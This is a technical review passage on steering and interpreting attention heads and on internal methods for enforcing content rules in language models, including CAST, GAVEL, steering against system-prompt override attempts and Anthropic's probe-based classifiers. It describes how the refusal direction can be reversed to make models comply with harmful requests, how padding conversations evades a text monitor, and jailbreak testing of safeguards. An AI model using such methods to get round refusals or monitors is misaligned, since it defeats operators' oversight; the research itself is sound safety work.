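Ablation can make a component look less important than it is, because other components may compensate for its loss. Wang and colleagues' backup heads in GPT-2 are one example. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled attention layers in a larger language model and found that later layers partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have explained the redundancy. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts.

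Disabling the filter heads lowered Llama's accuracy at picking an item, and backup components did not restore it, so the heads are hard to replace on that task. The small losses on counting and presence checks are harder to interpret. The model may never have used the heads for those tasks, or other components may have taken over. Either way, an operator who edited the heads would face the same difficulty, because the model could still do those tasks without them.

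Two studies from late 2026 show how uncertain the role of a well-known type of head can be. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) examined four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from a verb to its subject, such as from "is" to "flower" in "The flower by the bed is". They forced all four heads to attend only to "bed", then checked whether the model was more likely to continue with a word that suits a bed, such as "made", than one that suits a flower, such as "blooming".

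They scored the model's preference on a scale from 0, where it predicts as if the bed were the only noun in the sentence, to 1, where it predicts as if the flower were. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the flower as the subject. It was also unclear whether these heads mattered more than others. Forcing four random heads had a larger effect in 12.3% of simulations when the researchers compared pairs of words, and in 3.5% when they compared predictions for the model's whole vocabulary. Only the second figure is below their 5% threshold.

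The other study, *HeadMem* (2026), disabled "retrieval heads", which fetch information from earlier in a text. In Qwen2.5, this did more damage than disabling any of the random sets of heads. In Llama, disabling 16 retrieval heads did more damage than 20 of the 23 random sets, which is suggestive at best, but disabling 64 did more damage than all ten random sets of that size. Disabling a small group of heads can have little effect because other heads of the same type are still working.

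The evidence for filter heads is stronger than for either of these types. Sen Sharma and colleagues chose them for their effect on the model's answer, whereas earlier researchers picked the syntax heads by their attention patterns. Disabling filter heads also lowered the model's score on the main task by 77 percentage points, compared with less than one point for random heads.

A head can also do more than its name suggests. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) identified four heads in GPT-2 small that seemed to test whether a word had already appeared in the text. He compared them to Bloom filters, compact data structures that check whether an item belongs to a set and sometimes wrongly indicate that it does. In his first experiment, texts with more distinct words were also longer. When he held the length fixed, one of the four heads responded to every new word he tried, as ordinary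 heads did, so he reclassified it.

The effect of disabling these heads depended on what Balogh replaced their outputs with. He measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. When he set the outputs to zero, perplexity rose by 14.3% on sentences with repeated words and hardly changed on the others, as expected of heads that detect repetition. When he used the heads' average outputs instead, it rose by 9.3% on sentences with repetition and 13.0% on those without. Balogh considers the second method more reliable and concludes that the heads do more than detect repetition. An operator who disabled them to control how the model handles repetition would therefore also affect sentences without repetition.

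### Patches that mislead

A patch can change the output without revealing how the model normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when a researcher patches one direction in a vector instead of the whole vector.

For example, a vector might have two entries. The first records whether an item is a fruit, but no later layer reads it. The second would affect the answer, but it is zero in every normal run. If the source vector is (4, 0) and the destination vector is (0, 0), patching the whole vector gives (4, 0), and the answer stays the same because nothing reads the first entry.

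Now suppose the researcher patches only the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. The source vector's component along this direction is 4/√2 and the destination's is 0, so the patch adds

(4/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (2, 2)

The second entry is now 2 and the answer changes. The researcher may conclude that the model stores "is a fruit" along the diagonal and uses it to answer, but the patch activated a pathway that is normally dormant.

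In a reply to the paper, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that even explanations most researchers would accept can count as illusions under this definition, and that the practical examples resulted from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. They dispute how often the problem arises and what to call it, but the arithmetic above still holds. A sensible precaution is to compare the patch with one that replaces the whole vector, and to be suspicious if the narrower patch works much better.

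The main filter-head results pass this check easily because they come from replacing whole queries. Patching only selected pieces of the queries gave roughly the same score, which raises no concern either. In another doubtful result from Wong and colleagues, changing the single direction scored 0.747 in one of Llama's two tests, while replacing the whole vector scored only 0.178. They suggest that the whole vector brought in information that conflicted with the surrounding text, which is plausible, but an illusion could produce the same pattern.

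### Finding a component and knowing where to edit

Knowing where a model holds some information may be little help in changing it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this with facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that restores normal values in a corrupted run. They then edited the weights of different layers to change the fact. The tracing results barely predicted which layer was best to edit.

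Later work suggests that the answer depends on how researchers locate the fact. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguished the components that look up a fact from those that merely affect the output when patched. Editing the lookup components worked better when the wording changed, and made the removed information harder to relearn. So location can help researchers choose where to edit, but a strong patching effect is not enough to identify the right place.

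The objection applies to some edits of filter heads more than others. Sen Sharma and colleagues found the heads by replacing their queries, so they have already tested that edit. Changing the heads' weights is a different intervention, and the patching scores don't predict whether it will work.

Studies of multiple-choice questions show that an auditor can sometimes read a model's choice at a point where editing it would barely change the answer. Wong and colleagues could tell which option the model had selected as soon as it had read the last one. But patching that information at that point had almost no effect on the answer, and it became effective only at the final token before the reply.

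Goel and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between the two sides of one attention pattern. Suppressing "refuse and redirect" in the queries reliably restored the correct answer, but suppressing "harm detection" on the correct option did not, although the two features act together. Increasing "harm detection" on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but required changes in more layers, including earlier ones. They suspect that the model spreads its assessment of harm across many layers, which would make it easier to intervene on the query.

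## Steering benchmarks that change what attention heads look for

In the patching experiments, the researchers changed a criterion by overwriting the heads' queries. A shop could hardly do this for every customer, because overwriting a query also erases what the customer asked for. Query-space steering instead adds a vector to the query, which shifts it but keeps the customer's request. An operator with a standing content rule would need this kind of edit. Several groups have measured the effects of such edits, though mostly on traits such as power-seeking rather than on the choice of an item from a list.

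### Adding to a query instead of replacing it

In *DISCO*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) added steering vectors to the queries and values of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each vector is computed in the usual way, as the average last-token activation over texts that show a trait minus the average over texts that do not. A positive steering strength promotes the trait, and a negative one suppresses it.

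If a head's query is q, the steering vector is r and the strength is λ, the score of a token with key k becomes

(q + λr)·k / √d = q·k / √d + λ r·k / √d

The first term on the right is the old score, which patching would discard. If the prompt asks for a vehicle, the scooter might score 4, the peach 1 and the phone 0. Patching in a fruit query replaces all three scores, whereas a steering vector for fruit adds to them, so the peach overtakes the scooter only if the vector raises its score by more than 3 relative to the scooter's. A steering strength that works in one prompt may therefore fail in another where the old scores are further apart. Steering and patching give the same result if λ is 1 and r is the exact difference between the two queries, but a vector averaged over many texts will rarely match that difference for any particular prompt.

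Sen Sharma and colleagues patched the last two tokens, while Torop and colleagues steered every token. Steering every token also changes how the model processes the list, which might alter the match flags it stores there.

GPT-4o scored how strongly each answer showed a trait, from 1 to 4. In Llama, steering the queries raised power-seeking from 1.83 to 2.54, and steering queries and values together raised it to 3.11. Steering the queries alone suppressed power-seeking most, lowering the score to 1.22. In Gemma, steering the queries to promote power-seeking raised the score only from 1.62 to 1.73.

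The experiment closest to item selection used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt contains a right and a wrong answer, and the model has to pick one. Query steering raised Llama's accuracy from 72.0% to 84.4%, while value steering raised it to 79.0%. When the model had to write its own answers, value steering did much better than query steering. Torop and colleagues suggest that query steering is more useful when the prompt already contains the candidates, because it redirects attention among them. That would make query steering promising for filter heads, although in Gemma the two methods were less than a point apart on the multiple-choice version.

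In the power, wealth and corrigibility tests, steering strength was limited so that no more than 3% of answers in a validation set were ungrammatical or incoherent. Within this limit, vectors applied to attention queries could be three to eight times as large as those applied to attention values. But the check covered only answers to questions about the trait being steered, so it could not detect damage to an unrelated ability such as arithmetic.

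### Why suppressing one item promotes others

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, looked for that damage and traced much of it to the softmax. Adding the same number to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when the softmax divides by the total. Steering therefore affects attention only by changing the gaps between scores. For two tokens i and j, the gap changes by

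λ r·(kᵢ − kⱼ) / √d

For the same reason, adding one vector to all the keys has no effect, as Torop and colleagues showed. The addition shifts all of a given query's scores by the same amount.

This causes a problem when steering is meant to exclude an item. In the fruit prompt, scores of 4 for the peach, 1 for the scooter and 0 for the phone give attention weights of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. If steering lowers only the peach's score, to 1, the weights become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The peach loses more than half of its attention but still ties for first place. The scooter's share rises about ninefold, from 0.047 to 0.42, even though its score is unchanged and the customer did not ask for a scooter.

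A large enough push would rule out the peach, but the attention it would have received would still go to whichever item scored next highest. If an engineer steers a shop's assistant away from knives, that item might be a crossbow whose key happens to match the steering vector poorly. A test of exclusion therefore has to record what the model chooses instead.

Editing the values avoids this coupling. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the values at chosen positions by a constant, which changes what those positions contribute without affecting the head's other contributions. However, the paper's default setting, which cuts a value to a quarter of its size, would reduce the peach's contribution only from 0.94 to about 0.23, still well above the scooter's 0.05. The engineer would have to cut the peach's value by about 95% to make the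 two contributions equal.

### Attention rerouting

Luo and colleagues call the unwanted movement of attention "rerouting". They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary tasks and found, for each head, the smallest set of tokens that received 80% of its attention. They call these focus tokens and the rest tail tokens. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 were focus tokens. When they added a power-seeking vector to the queries, the focus tokens lost at least 10% of a head's total attention in 31% of cases, where a case is one head at one generation step.

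One school maths problem said that a pizza delivery cost $15 and asked for the total with a tip of one fifth. The steered model replied that it could not solve it because the price of the pizza was missing. At one fixed steering strength, the model wrongly claimed that information was missing in 11 of 100 problems, while the unsteered model never did. An AI shop assistant with the same fault might tell customers that an item had no price when the catalogue listed one.

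Making the steering vector orthogonal to all the differences between keys would stop it from moving attention, but it would also remove the vector's entire effect, because an edit to the query can affect the head's output only by changing attention. Luo and colleagues tried an approximate version of this remedy, which removes only the directions along which keys vary most. Removing the directions that accounted for just 20% of the variation eliminated most of the steering effect.

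Their method, SKOP, removes less. They run the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary prompts and, for each head, subtract the keys of tail tokens from the keys of focus tokens. They then find the few directions that account for 90% of these differences, measured by their squared size, and delete those directions from the steering vector:

new r = r − UUᵀr

The columns of U are the directions to delete. If focus and tail tokens differ only in the first entry of their keys, and the steering vector is (2, 3), SKOP changes it to (0, 3). The new vector can no longer shift attention from focus tokens to tail tokens, but can still shift it between focus tokens whose keys differ in the second entry. Luo and colleagues apply this correction to the 20% of heads where the steering vector would cause the most rerouting, and use the original vector in the rest.

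| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsteered | Plain query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking (1–4) | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Corrigibility (1–4) | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| True and informative answers (%) | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| School maths, GSM8K (%) | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |
| Science questions, ARC (%) | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| Common sense, HellaSwag (%) | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |

SKOP keeps nearly all of the steering and most of the model's abilities. It also did better on maths than CAST, a method that steers only when the input meets a condition, which scored 41.8%. The maths figures are averages over the four traits and come from only 100 problems. Luo and colleagues chose the strength that steered each trait best, which makes plain steering look especially destructive. In the fixed-strength test with the power-seeking vector, accuracy on the maths problems fell from 75% to 53% under plain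 steering and to 70% under SKOP.

A control shows that SKOP's improvement doesn't come simply from weaker steering. The control shortened the vectors in the high-risk heads to the length SKOP would have left, without changing their direction. It scored almost the same as SKOP for true and informative answers (64.5 against 64.1), but averaged only 36.4% on maths and common sense, against 62.6% for SKOP.

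It is unclear whether SKOP would help with a content rule. In the fruit prompt, the peach has 0.94 of the attention, so it is the only focus token, and the scooter belongs to the tail. The operator wants to move attention from the peach to the scooter, but SKOP suppresses that kind of movement. Luo and colleagues suspect that their steering still works mainly because attention can move among focus tokens, which would be little help when a filter head has only one. The outcome would depend on whether the directions SKOP deletes overlap with those that separate weapons from other goods, which nobody has measured.

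### Long prompts

Steering becomes less reliable as prompts grow, which matters for a shop's assistant that may have to read a long catalogue. Luo and colleagues built a steering vector from prompts with and without an instruction to put the whole response in quotation marks. They added it to Llama-3.1-8B during a task that required retrieving a fact hidden in a long text, then measured both the formatting and the retrieval.

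| Prompt length (tokens) | Formatting, plain steering | Formatting, SKOP | Retrieval, unsteered | Retrieval, plain steering | Retrieval, SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 88.5% | 84.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 4K | 65.5% | 79.8% | 99.8% | 89.1% | 95.0% |
| 16K | 36.4% | 71.6% | 97.8% | 72.6% | 88.2% |

Plain steering looks harmless at 1,000 tokens, but at 16,000 tokens it produced the required format in barely a third of cases and reduced the model's retrieval accuracy by a quarter. A developer who tested only short prompts would have missed this. SKOP did better on both measures, but it still reduced retrieval accuracy by almost ten points.

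The softmax may explain this. Suppose the sought token scores 10 and every other token scores 0. With 1,000 other tokens, the sought token receives 0.96 of the attention, and an edit that narrows the gap by 2 lowers that to 0.75. With 16,000 other tokens, the same edit lowers it from 0.58 to 0.16. Each of the other tokens gains almost nothing, but together they take most of the sought token's attention. These numbers are invented. The experiment covered one model and one formatting rule, so the exact rate of decline may not carry over to other edits.

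### Directing attention to marked text

The methods described so far add the same vector whatever the prompt contains. Prompt highlighting instead raises the model's attention to tokens that a person or program has marked. PASTA does this in selected heads by reducing the weight of all unmarked tokens. SpotLight adjusts all heads until the marked tokens receive a target share of the attention. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes both as ways to make instructions more influential.

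Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, edit the keys of the marked tokens instead. In its simplest form, the edit is

new k = k + gPk

where P keeps only the part of the key that lies along certain directions, and g sets the strength. To find the directions, they compared the keys of the same passage when it came with a relevant question and with an irrelevant one. In a causal model, a passage's keys can differ in this way only if the question comes first. The directions may therefore have something in common with match flags, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

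One of their tests gives the model an old fact and a new one, then asks a question it should answer with the new fact. Qwen3-4B did so 45.0% of the time. Putting asterisks around the new fact raised this to 57.7%, PASTA raised it to 97.2%, and the key edit raised it to 99.0%. Highlighting can thus make a model choose the right item almost every time when somebody already knows which item to mark.

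In another test, the answer was in one of 30 passages. Models usually do worst when the answer is near the middle, but highlighting the middle passages made them do well there. Highlighting all 30 did not have the same benefit and sometimes made performance in the middle worse. This fits the softmax argument, since raising every passage's score does little to change the gaps between scores.

All of these tests promoted the marked text. The nearest test of exclusion is by He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, who tried to make models ignore a user's unsupported claim. The model first quotes the parts of the prompt that contain the claim and the parts that contain relevant evidence. Then, while it answers, the method multiplies the attention on the claim by a constant α, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and raises the share of the evidence.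 If the claim had a share s of the attention, the suppression step changes it to

new share = αs / (1 − (1 − α)s)

He et al. set α to 0.3 for Qwen3.5-9B. In the fruit example, that would lower the peach's share only from 0.94 to about 0.82, so the method is better suited to text that has some influence on a head than to an item that dominates it.

The edit reduced how often Qwen3.5-9B repeated the user's false claim from 24.5% of cases to 6.0%. Applying the same edit to random tokens raised the rate to 30.2%, so finding the right tokens matters. Suppressing the claim completely (α = 0) reduced the rate further, to 1.9%. But when the user's claim was true, complete suppression lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 92.9%, a loss of about eight questions out of 182.

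An operator who can locate the unwanted text has simpler options, such as deleting it. He and colleagues compared their steering method with one that rewrites the prompt to filter its content. Rewriting cut agreement with false claims to 9.3%, but the model then used the supplied evidence in only 31.3% of cases, down from 50.5%. In two-turn conversations, they also told the model to distinguish evidence from unsupported claims. When evidence conflicted with a false claim, this instruction raised correct answers from 30.1% to 52.6%, while steering raised them to 75.1%.

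Zeng and colleagues tested their value edit on conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt that asks for English and a user who asks for French. They strengthened the system prompt's instruction and weakened the user's. On one simple set of conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt 6.8% of the time without the edit and 83.5% with it. Reweighting attention scored lower than the value edit in every setting of this benchmark. The value edit lowered the average score by only 2 points when the two instructions agreed, but it lowered scores on two tests of resistance to attacks by 7.5 to 8.6 points.

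In these experiments, He and colleagues suppressed a claim that the model had already quoted, and Zeng and colleagues suppressed an instruction whose position they knew. Neither experiment required the model to exclude whatever satisfied a criterion. A rule against weapons is harder to apply, because something has to recognise the weapons in each new catalogue. Filter heads might recognise them, and a method like the ones in these experiments could then suppress them, but nobody has tested the combination.

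### Choosing which heads to steer

Steering too many heads can make a model perform worse than not steering it at all. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) steered the outputs of attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat towards truthful answers. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the model scored 28.5% without steering, 39.8% with 30 well-chosen heads steered, and 17.8% with all 1,024 heads steered using the same settings.

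A common way to choose heads is to train a simple classifier on each one and keep those that best separate examples of the trait from counterexamples, as Torop and colleagues did. As with probes generally, a head chosen this way may contain the information without affecting the answer. *COMPASS* (2026) reports that steering the heads that best distinguished correct from incorrect maths answers helped little or not at all, and sometimes did harm. In *ChainSearch* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning, choosing heads by how far apart their values were for the two kinds of example was not consistently better than choosing them at random.

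A better classifier may help identify which heads to steer. Zhan and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network that compresses each head's output into a short code, then scored each head by how well its code separated truthful from untruthful answers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering the heads chosen by a linear probe lowered the benchmark score from 40.2% to 24.5%, while steering the heads chosen by their method raised it to 44.4%. Part of the gain may come from the strength of the edits, since they also steered higher-scoring heads more strongly. Their method still ranks heads by the information that can be read from their outputs, but it was effective on this task.

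Other methods select heads by their output. *COMPASS* selects heads by how much they shift the scores of the next token, which improved accuracy on short maths questions in three models. Zeng and colleagues select heads that contribute more to the next token from the user's instruction than from the system prompt. Steering every head gave them similar compliance but made repetitive, broken output 14 times as common, though still rare at 0.29%. *LocUS* (2026) starts with words related to a concept, such as "awful" and "great" for sentiment, and picks heads whose outputs resemble those words. For a rule about weapons, this would probably find heads whose outputs relate to weapons. It might miss a filter head that applies the criterion "is a weapon", because the same head applies "is a fruit" when the prompt asks for fruit, so its usual output might not resemble words about weapons.

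The heads with the strongest steering effect may also do the most damage when steered. Luo and colleagues compared heads chosen by a classifier with the high-risk heads that SKOP corrects. Steering the high-risk heads was more effective at making the model truthful, but it also did more damage to maths and common sense. Switching off steering in those heads entirely lost part of the steering effect and still left the model with lower scores on the ability tests than SKOP did.

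There is stronger evidence that filter heads perform selection than there is for most of these groups, because Sen Sharma and colleagues chose them for their joint effect on which item the model picks. But they searched for heads that worked well when the whole query changed, and a different set may work better for a small addition to the query. None of the steering studies ran the direct test, which is to average the 79 heads' queries over many prompts that ask for weapons, subtract the average for other requests, and add the difference to the heads' queries with a negative strength while the model chooses from new lists.

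## Trials of internal methods for enforcing content rules

Several groups have tried to enforce content rules from inside a model without using filter heads. Most worked on refusal rather than on choosing items from a list. Some trials also included the tools an operator would otherwise use, such as prompts, fine-tuning and text classifiers.

### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream has a large effect on whether a chat model refuses. Shifting a model's activations one way along this direction made it refuse harmless requests, and shifting them the other way made it comply with harmful ones. The edit was simple but indiscriminate. For example, a model steered towards refusal would refuse to name two countries that use the euro.

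Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how this kind of steering works in three small open models. They used the steered and unsteered runs as the two sides of a patching experiment to estimate how much each connection between components contributed wherever the two runs predicted different words. About 10% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect. Steering vectors obtained by different methods relied on nearly the same connections.

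Researchers studying refusal steering tested whether it works by changing where heads attend. At each step they recorded the unsteered model's attention weights and forced the steered model to use them. This reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83% on average, while freezing the values that the heads copy reduced it by 64%. Refusal steering therefore mostly changes what heads copy, whereas a filter head's criterion acts by changing where the head attends, so success at steering refusal is weak evidence that editing a filter head's query would work.

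Goel and colleagues found that queries were important when Claude 3.5 Haiku withheld a correct answer, but the answers were already in the prompt, so the heads could select among them. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal and warn that some of their findings may be specific to it. They also added the refusal direction themselves, so their experiment doesn't show how a model decides that a request is harmful, which enforcing a content rule also requires.

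### Conditional Activation Steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, handled the decision and the refusal separately. Their method, CAST, uses a condition vector to test the input and a behaviour vector to produce the refusal:

new h = h + f(s) × α × v

Here h is the residual-stream vector, v is the behaviour vector and α is the steering strength. The number s measures how closely h lines up with the condition vector c, and f(s) is 1 if s falls on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. If f(s) is 0, the model runs as usual.

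To calculate s, CAST takes the part of h that lies along c and computes its cosine similarity with h itself. If h is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), the part along c is (3, 0) and s is 3/5, or 0.6. With a rule to refuse above 0.5, CAST would add the refusal vector and keep adding it for the rest of the reply. (In practice the method also applies a function that compresses large values.)

For a general rule against harmful requests, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a harmless one. They averaged the model's internal values over each prompt and used the direction along which these averages varied most across both groups as the "harmful" vector. They then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the two groups, and for whether to refuse above or below that threshold. In one model, Hermes 2 Pro, the resulting rule refused prompts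 when s was below 0.048. A prompt that aligned closely with the "harmful" vector was therefore probably harmless, so the vector's name could easily mislead an auditor.

These are the refusal rates on prompts that the researchers had not used to build the vectors:

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, with CAST | Harmless, before | Harmless, with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
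| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 2 Chat 13B, which Meta had trained to refuse, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. CAST matched that without changing any weights. But the harmless prompts came from a general collection of everyday instructions, so few of them would have resembled harmful ones. The test therefore gives little evidence about how CAST handles harmless requests that do, such as one for a realistic prop knife for a play.

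For a second experiment with narrower categories, the researchers rewrote the same 1,300 everyday instructions to involve sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health advice, and built a condition vector for each category. Under a rule such as "if the input is hate speech or asks for a legal opinion, refuse", the two conditions are tested separately and the model refuses if either test is positive. This implements "or" more cleanly than adding the queries of filter heads, because each test gives a yes or no before the results are combined.

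A "not" rule is also easy to set up, since the operator only has to reverse the comparison. A health assistant, for example, can refuse everything except health questions. Rules of this kind also worked on categories missing from the training data, such as gambling and malware. They worked better when the permitted category was very different from the others. In tests, restricting a model to hate speech blocked other requests more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions. In most categories, CAST also did better than a prompt telling the model which requests to answer, although the prompt was simple.

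CAST would still be a poor fit for the shop that wants its assistant never to recommend weapons. A customer who asks for a present for a keen camper has not mentioned a weapon, so the request might not meet the condition, and the assistant could suggest a hunting knife. If the request did meet the condition, the assistant would refuse to suggest anything. CAST also made the model much worse at maths in the benchmark by Luo and colleagues.

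### GAVEL: rules built from smaller parts

A condition as broad as "harmful" is likely to cause false alarms. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid them by building each rule from smaller parts called cognitive elements. The paper defines 23 elements, each of which is something the model is doing or discussing, such as making a threat, telling someone to click a link, or dealing with payment details.

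Each element needs its own excitation data, a few hundred short texts that express it. The researchers asked the model to think about the element while revising each text, and recorded the outputs of its attention blocks as it wrote. They used these recordings to train a detector, a small recurrent network that gives a separate probability for each element. Because the probabilities don't have to sum to one, the detector can find several elements at the same token. It did so in 54% of the malicious conversations it caught, although each training example was built around a single element.

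A program then keeps a list of the elements that have appeared so far, usually over the whole conversation, and checks it against Boolean rules. The rule for phishing is:

creating content AND (telling someone to click OR telling someone to provide something OR personal information)

Suppose a user asks for a fake bank email that tells customers to send in their passwords. The detector should find "creating content" as the model drafts the email and "telling someone to provide something" when it writes the request for passwords, so the rule fires. If a user instead pastes in a suspicious email and asks whether it is genuine, the detector may find "personal information", but the rule should not fire because the model isn't creating content.

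However, the rule does not require its elements to be related. A model that wrote a birthday poem and, ten minutes later, told the same user to click a button to reset a password would meet both halves of the rule.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse, each with 100 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on similar subjects. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless conversations correctly left alone. The detection rates in this table are approximate, and follow from

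detection rate = 2 × (balanced accuracy) + (false-positive rate) − 1

| Method | What it relies on | Harmful conversations detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | Internal values, one label per element | 92% | under 1% |
| Activation classifier | Internal values, one label per kind of misuse | 91% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Text | 89% | 3% |
| CAST's condition test | Internal values | 78% | 60% |
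| RepBending | Fine-tuning the model to refuse | 77% | 2% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Text | 38% | 0% |

The comparison with the activation classifier is the most informative because both methods use values from inside the model and differ mainly in how finely they divide up the misuse. On phishing, the activation classifier flagged 35% of the harmless conversations and GAVEL flagged almost none, so dividing misuse into smaller parts seems to reduce false alarms.

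The false-positive rate in the table is probably too low, because GPT-4.1 wrote both the excitation data and the test conversations. GAVEL flagged 0.8% of ordinary conversations from one public collection and 8.8% from another. At the higher rate, a business that handled 10,000 conversations a day would get 880 false alarms daily.

Rozenfeld and colleagues ran only CAST's condition test, and they joined each long conversation into a single string, whereas CAST's designers had tested it on single prompts. On tax scams its balanced accuracy was 0.24, where guessing would score 0.5. Reversing the comparison would have raised that to 0.76, so the researchers may have left out CAST's search for the better direction. Even so, a false-positive rate of 60% suggests that the low false-positive rates in the original paper depended on harmless prompts that were easy to recognise.

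Given a description of each violation, GPT-4 detected plainly worded misuse as well as GAVEL did. When the researchers padded the conversations with innocent chatter, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% for conversations that encouraged delusions and 15% for election propaganda, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% in every category. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would be a harder test for GAVEL.

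In principle, a GAVEL rule can stop the model, replace its reply or steer it away from the violation. The paper tested only detection, not how well these interventions work.

GAVEL's detector is also a separate network that runs alongside the model, so, like any probe, it may detect information that the model doesn't use. This isn't a problem for an operator who only wants to block threats, but an auditor has to find the criterion that the model itself applies. Patching filter heads changes a model's choices, but nobody has shown that changing GAVEL's elements inside a model does. The detector may also miss omissions, since a shopping assistant that secretly avoids one manufacturer may never write anything about that manufacturer.

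### Steering against prompts and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (2025) tested prompting, fine-tuning and steering on 500 concepts to compare how well they make two Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the user's request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

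Prompting averaged 0.89. The best fine-tuning method averaged 0.74, and the best steering method, which learned its vector from examples, averaged 0.54. The usual difference-of-averages vector scored 0.24.

The benchmark also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text. A linear probe was among the best, with an AUC of 0.94 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The same probe's direction scored 0.10 when used for steering, which shows that a direction can be almost useless for controlling a concept even if it detects that concept very well.

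Some of these results may reflect how the researchers applied the methods. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal values into thousands of features that are mostly inactive, scored only 0.17 in *AxBench*. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and name the features. They came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, though LoRA had scored well below prompting.

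In all of those tests, the model had to include something, but most content rules require it to leave something out. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. They trained a steering vector on pairs of answers, one with a concept and one without. Training made the answer with the concept more likely when they added the vector with a positive strength, and the answer without it more likely when they removed the vector's direction from the model's internal values wherever it was present. After training, they suppressed a concept by adding the vector with a negative strength.

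They compared this with a system prompt telling the model to avoid the concept. In one test, users' requests invited the concept. In another, which used 20 rules, users told the model to ignore its system prompt. Scores again run from 0 to 2, and higher means better suppression without losing relevance or fluency.

| Model | Inviting requests: prompt | Inviting requests: steering | Override attempts: prompt before the user's message | Override attempts: prompt after it | Override attempts: steering |
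|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

In tests by Wu and colleagues, a system prompt enforced the rule better when users cooperated, but steering enforced it better when users tried to get round it. This is the best evidence so far that an internal edit can do something a prompt cannot. Users could more easily get the larger model to ignore its system prompt, which Wu and colleagues attribute to its being better at following instructions, including an attacker's. A user cannot override a steering vector in the same way, because it is not part of the conversation.

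The prompt did worse when the rule was repeated after the content, which is discouraging because an engineer might try this to make filter heads more useful. Placing the rule after the user's message did help against a different attack, which filled the prompt with many examples of the rule being broken. Against that attack, the rule held up about as well as steering, and much better than when it came before the message.

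These were open models from early 2025, and a model trained to prioritize its system prompt might resist the override attempts better. The 20 rules also covered things a simple program could check, such as whether an answer includes a telephone number. A rule such as "never recommend a weapon" is harder to check and perhaps harder to capture in one vector.

### Probes in deployed safeguards

AI companies have adopted a different internal method, in which probes compute a score from the model's internal values and the conversation is blocked if the score is too high. This doesn't change how the model works. Probes are attractive because they add little computation, since the model has already computed the values they use. Anthropic estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs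 about 8 billion.

Anthropic described its system in Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The rule concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes, and passes suspicious ones to a classifier made by fine-tuning a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two:

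final score = 0.55 × (probe) + 0.45 × (classifier)

During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges on for further checking, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%. An earlier version had refused 0.38%. The new system also used about 40 times less computation than running a classifier of this kind on every exchange. Testers spent roughly 1,700 hours trying to break the system and found one serious weakness, but no single jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

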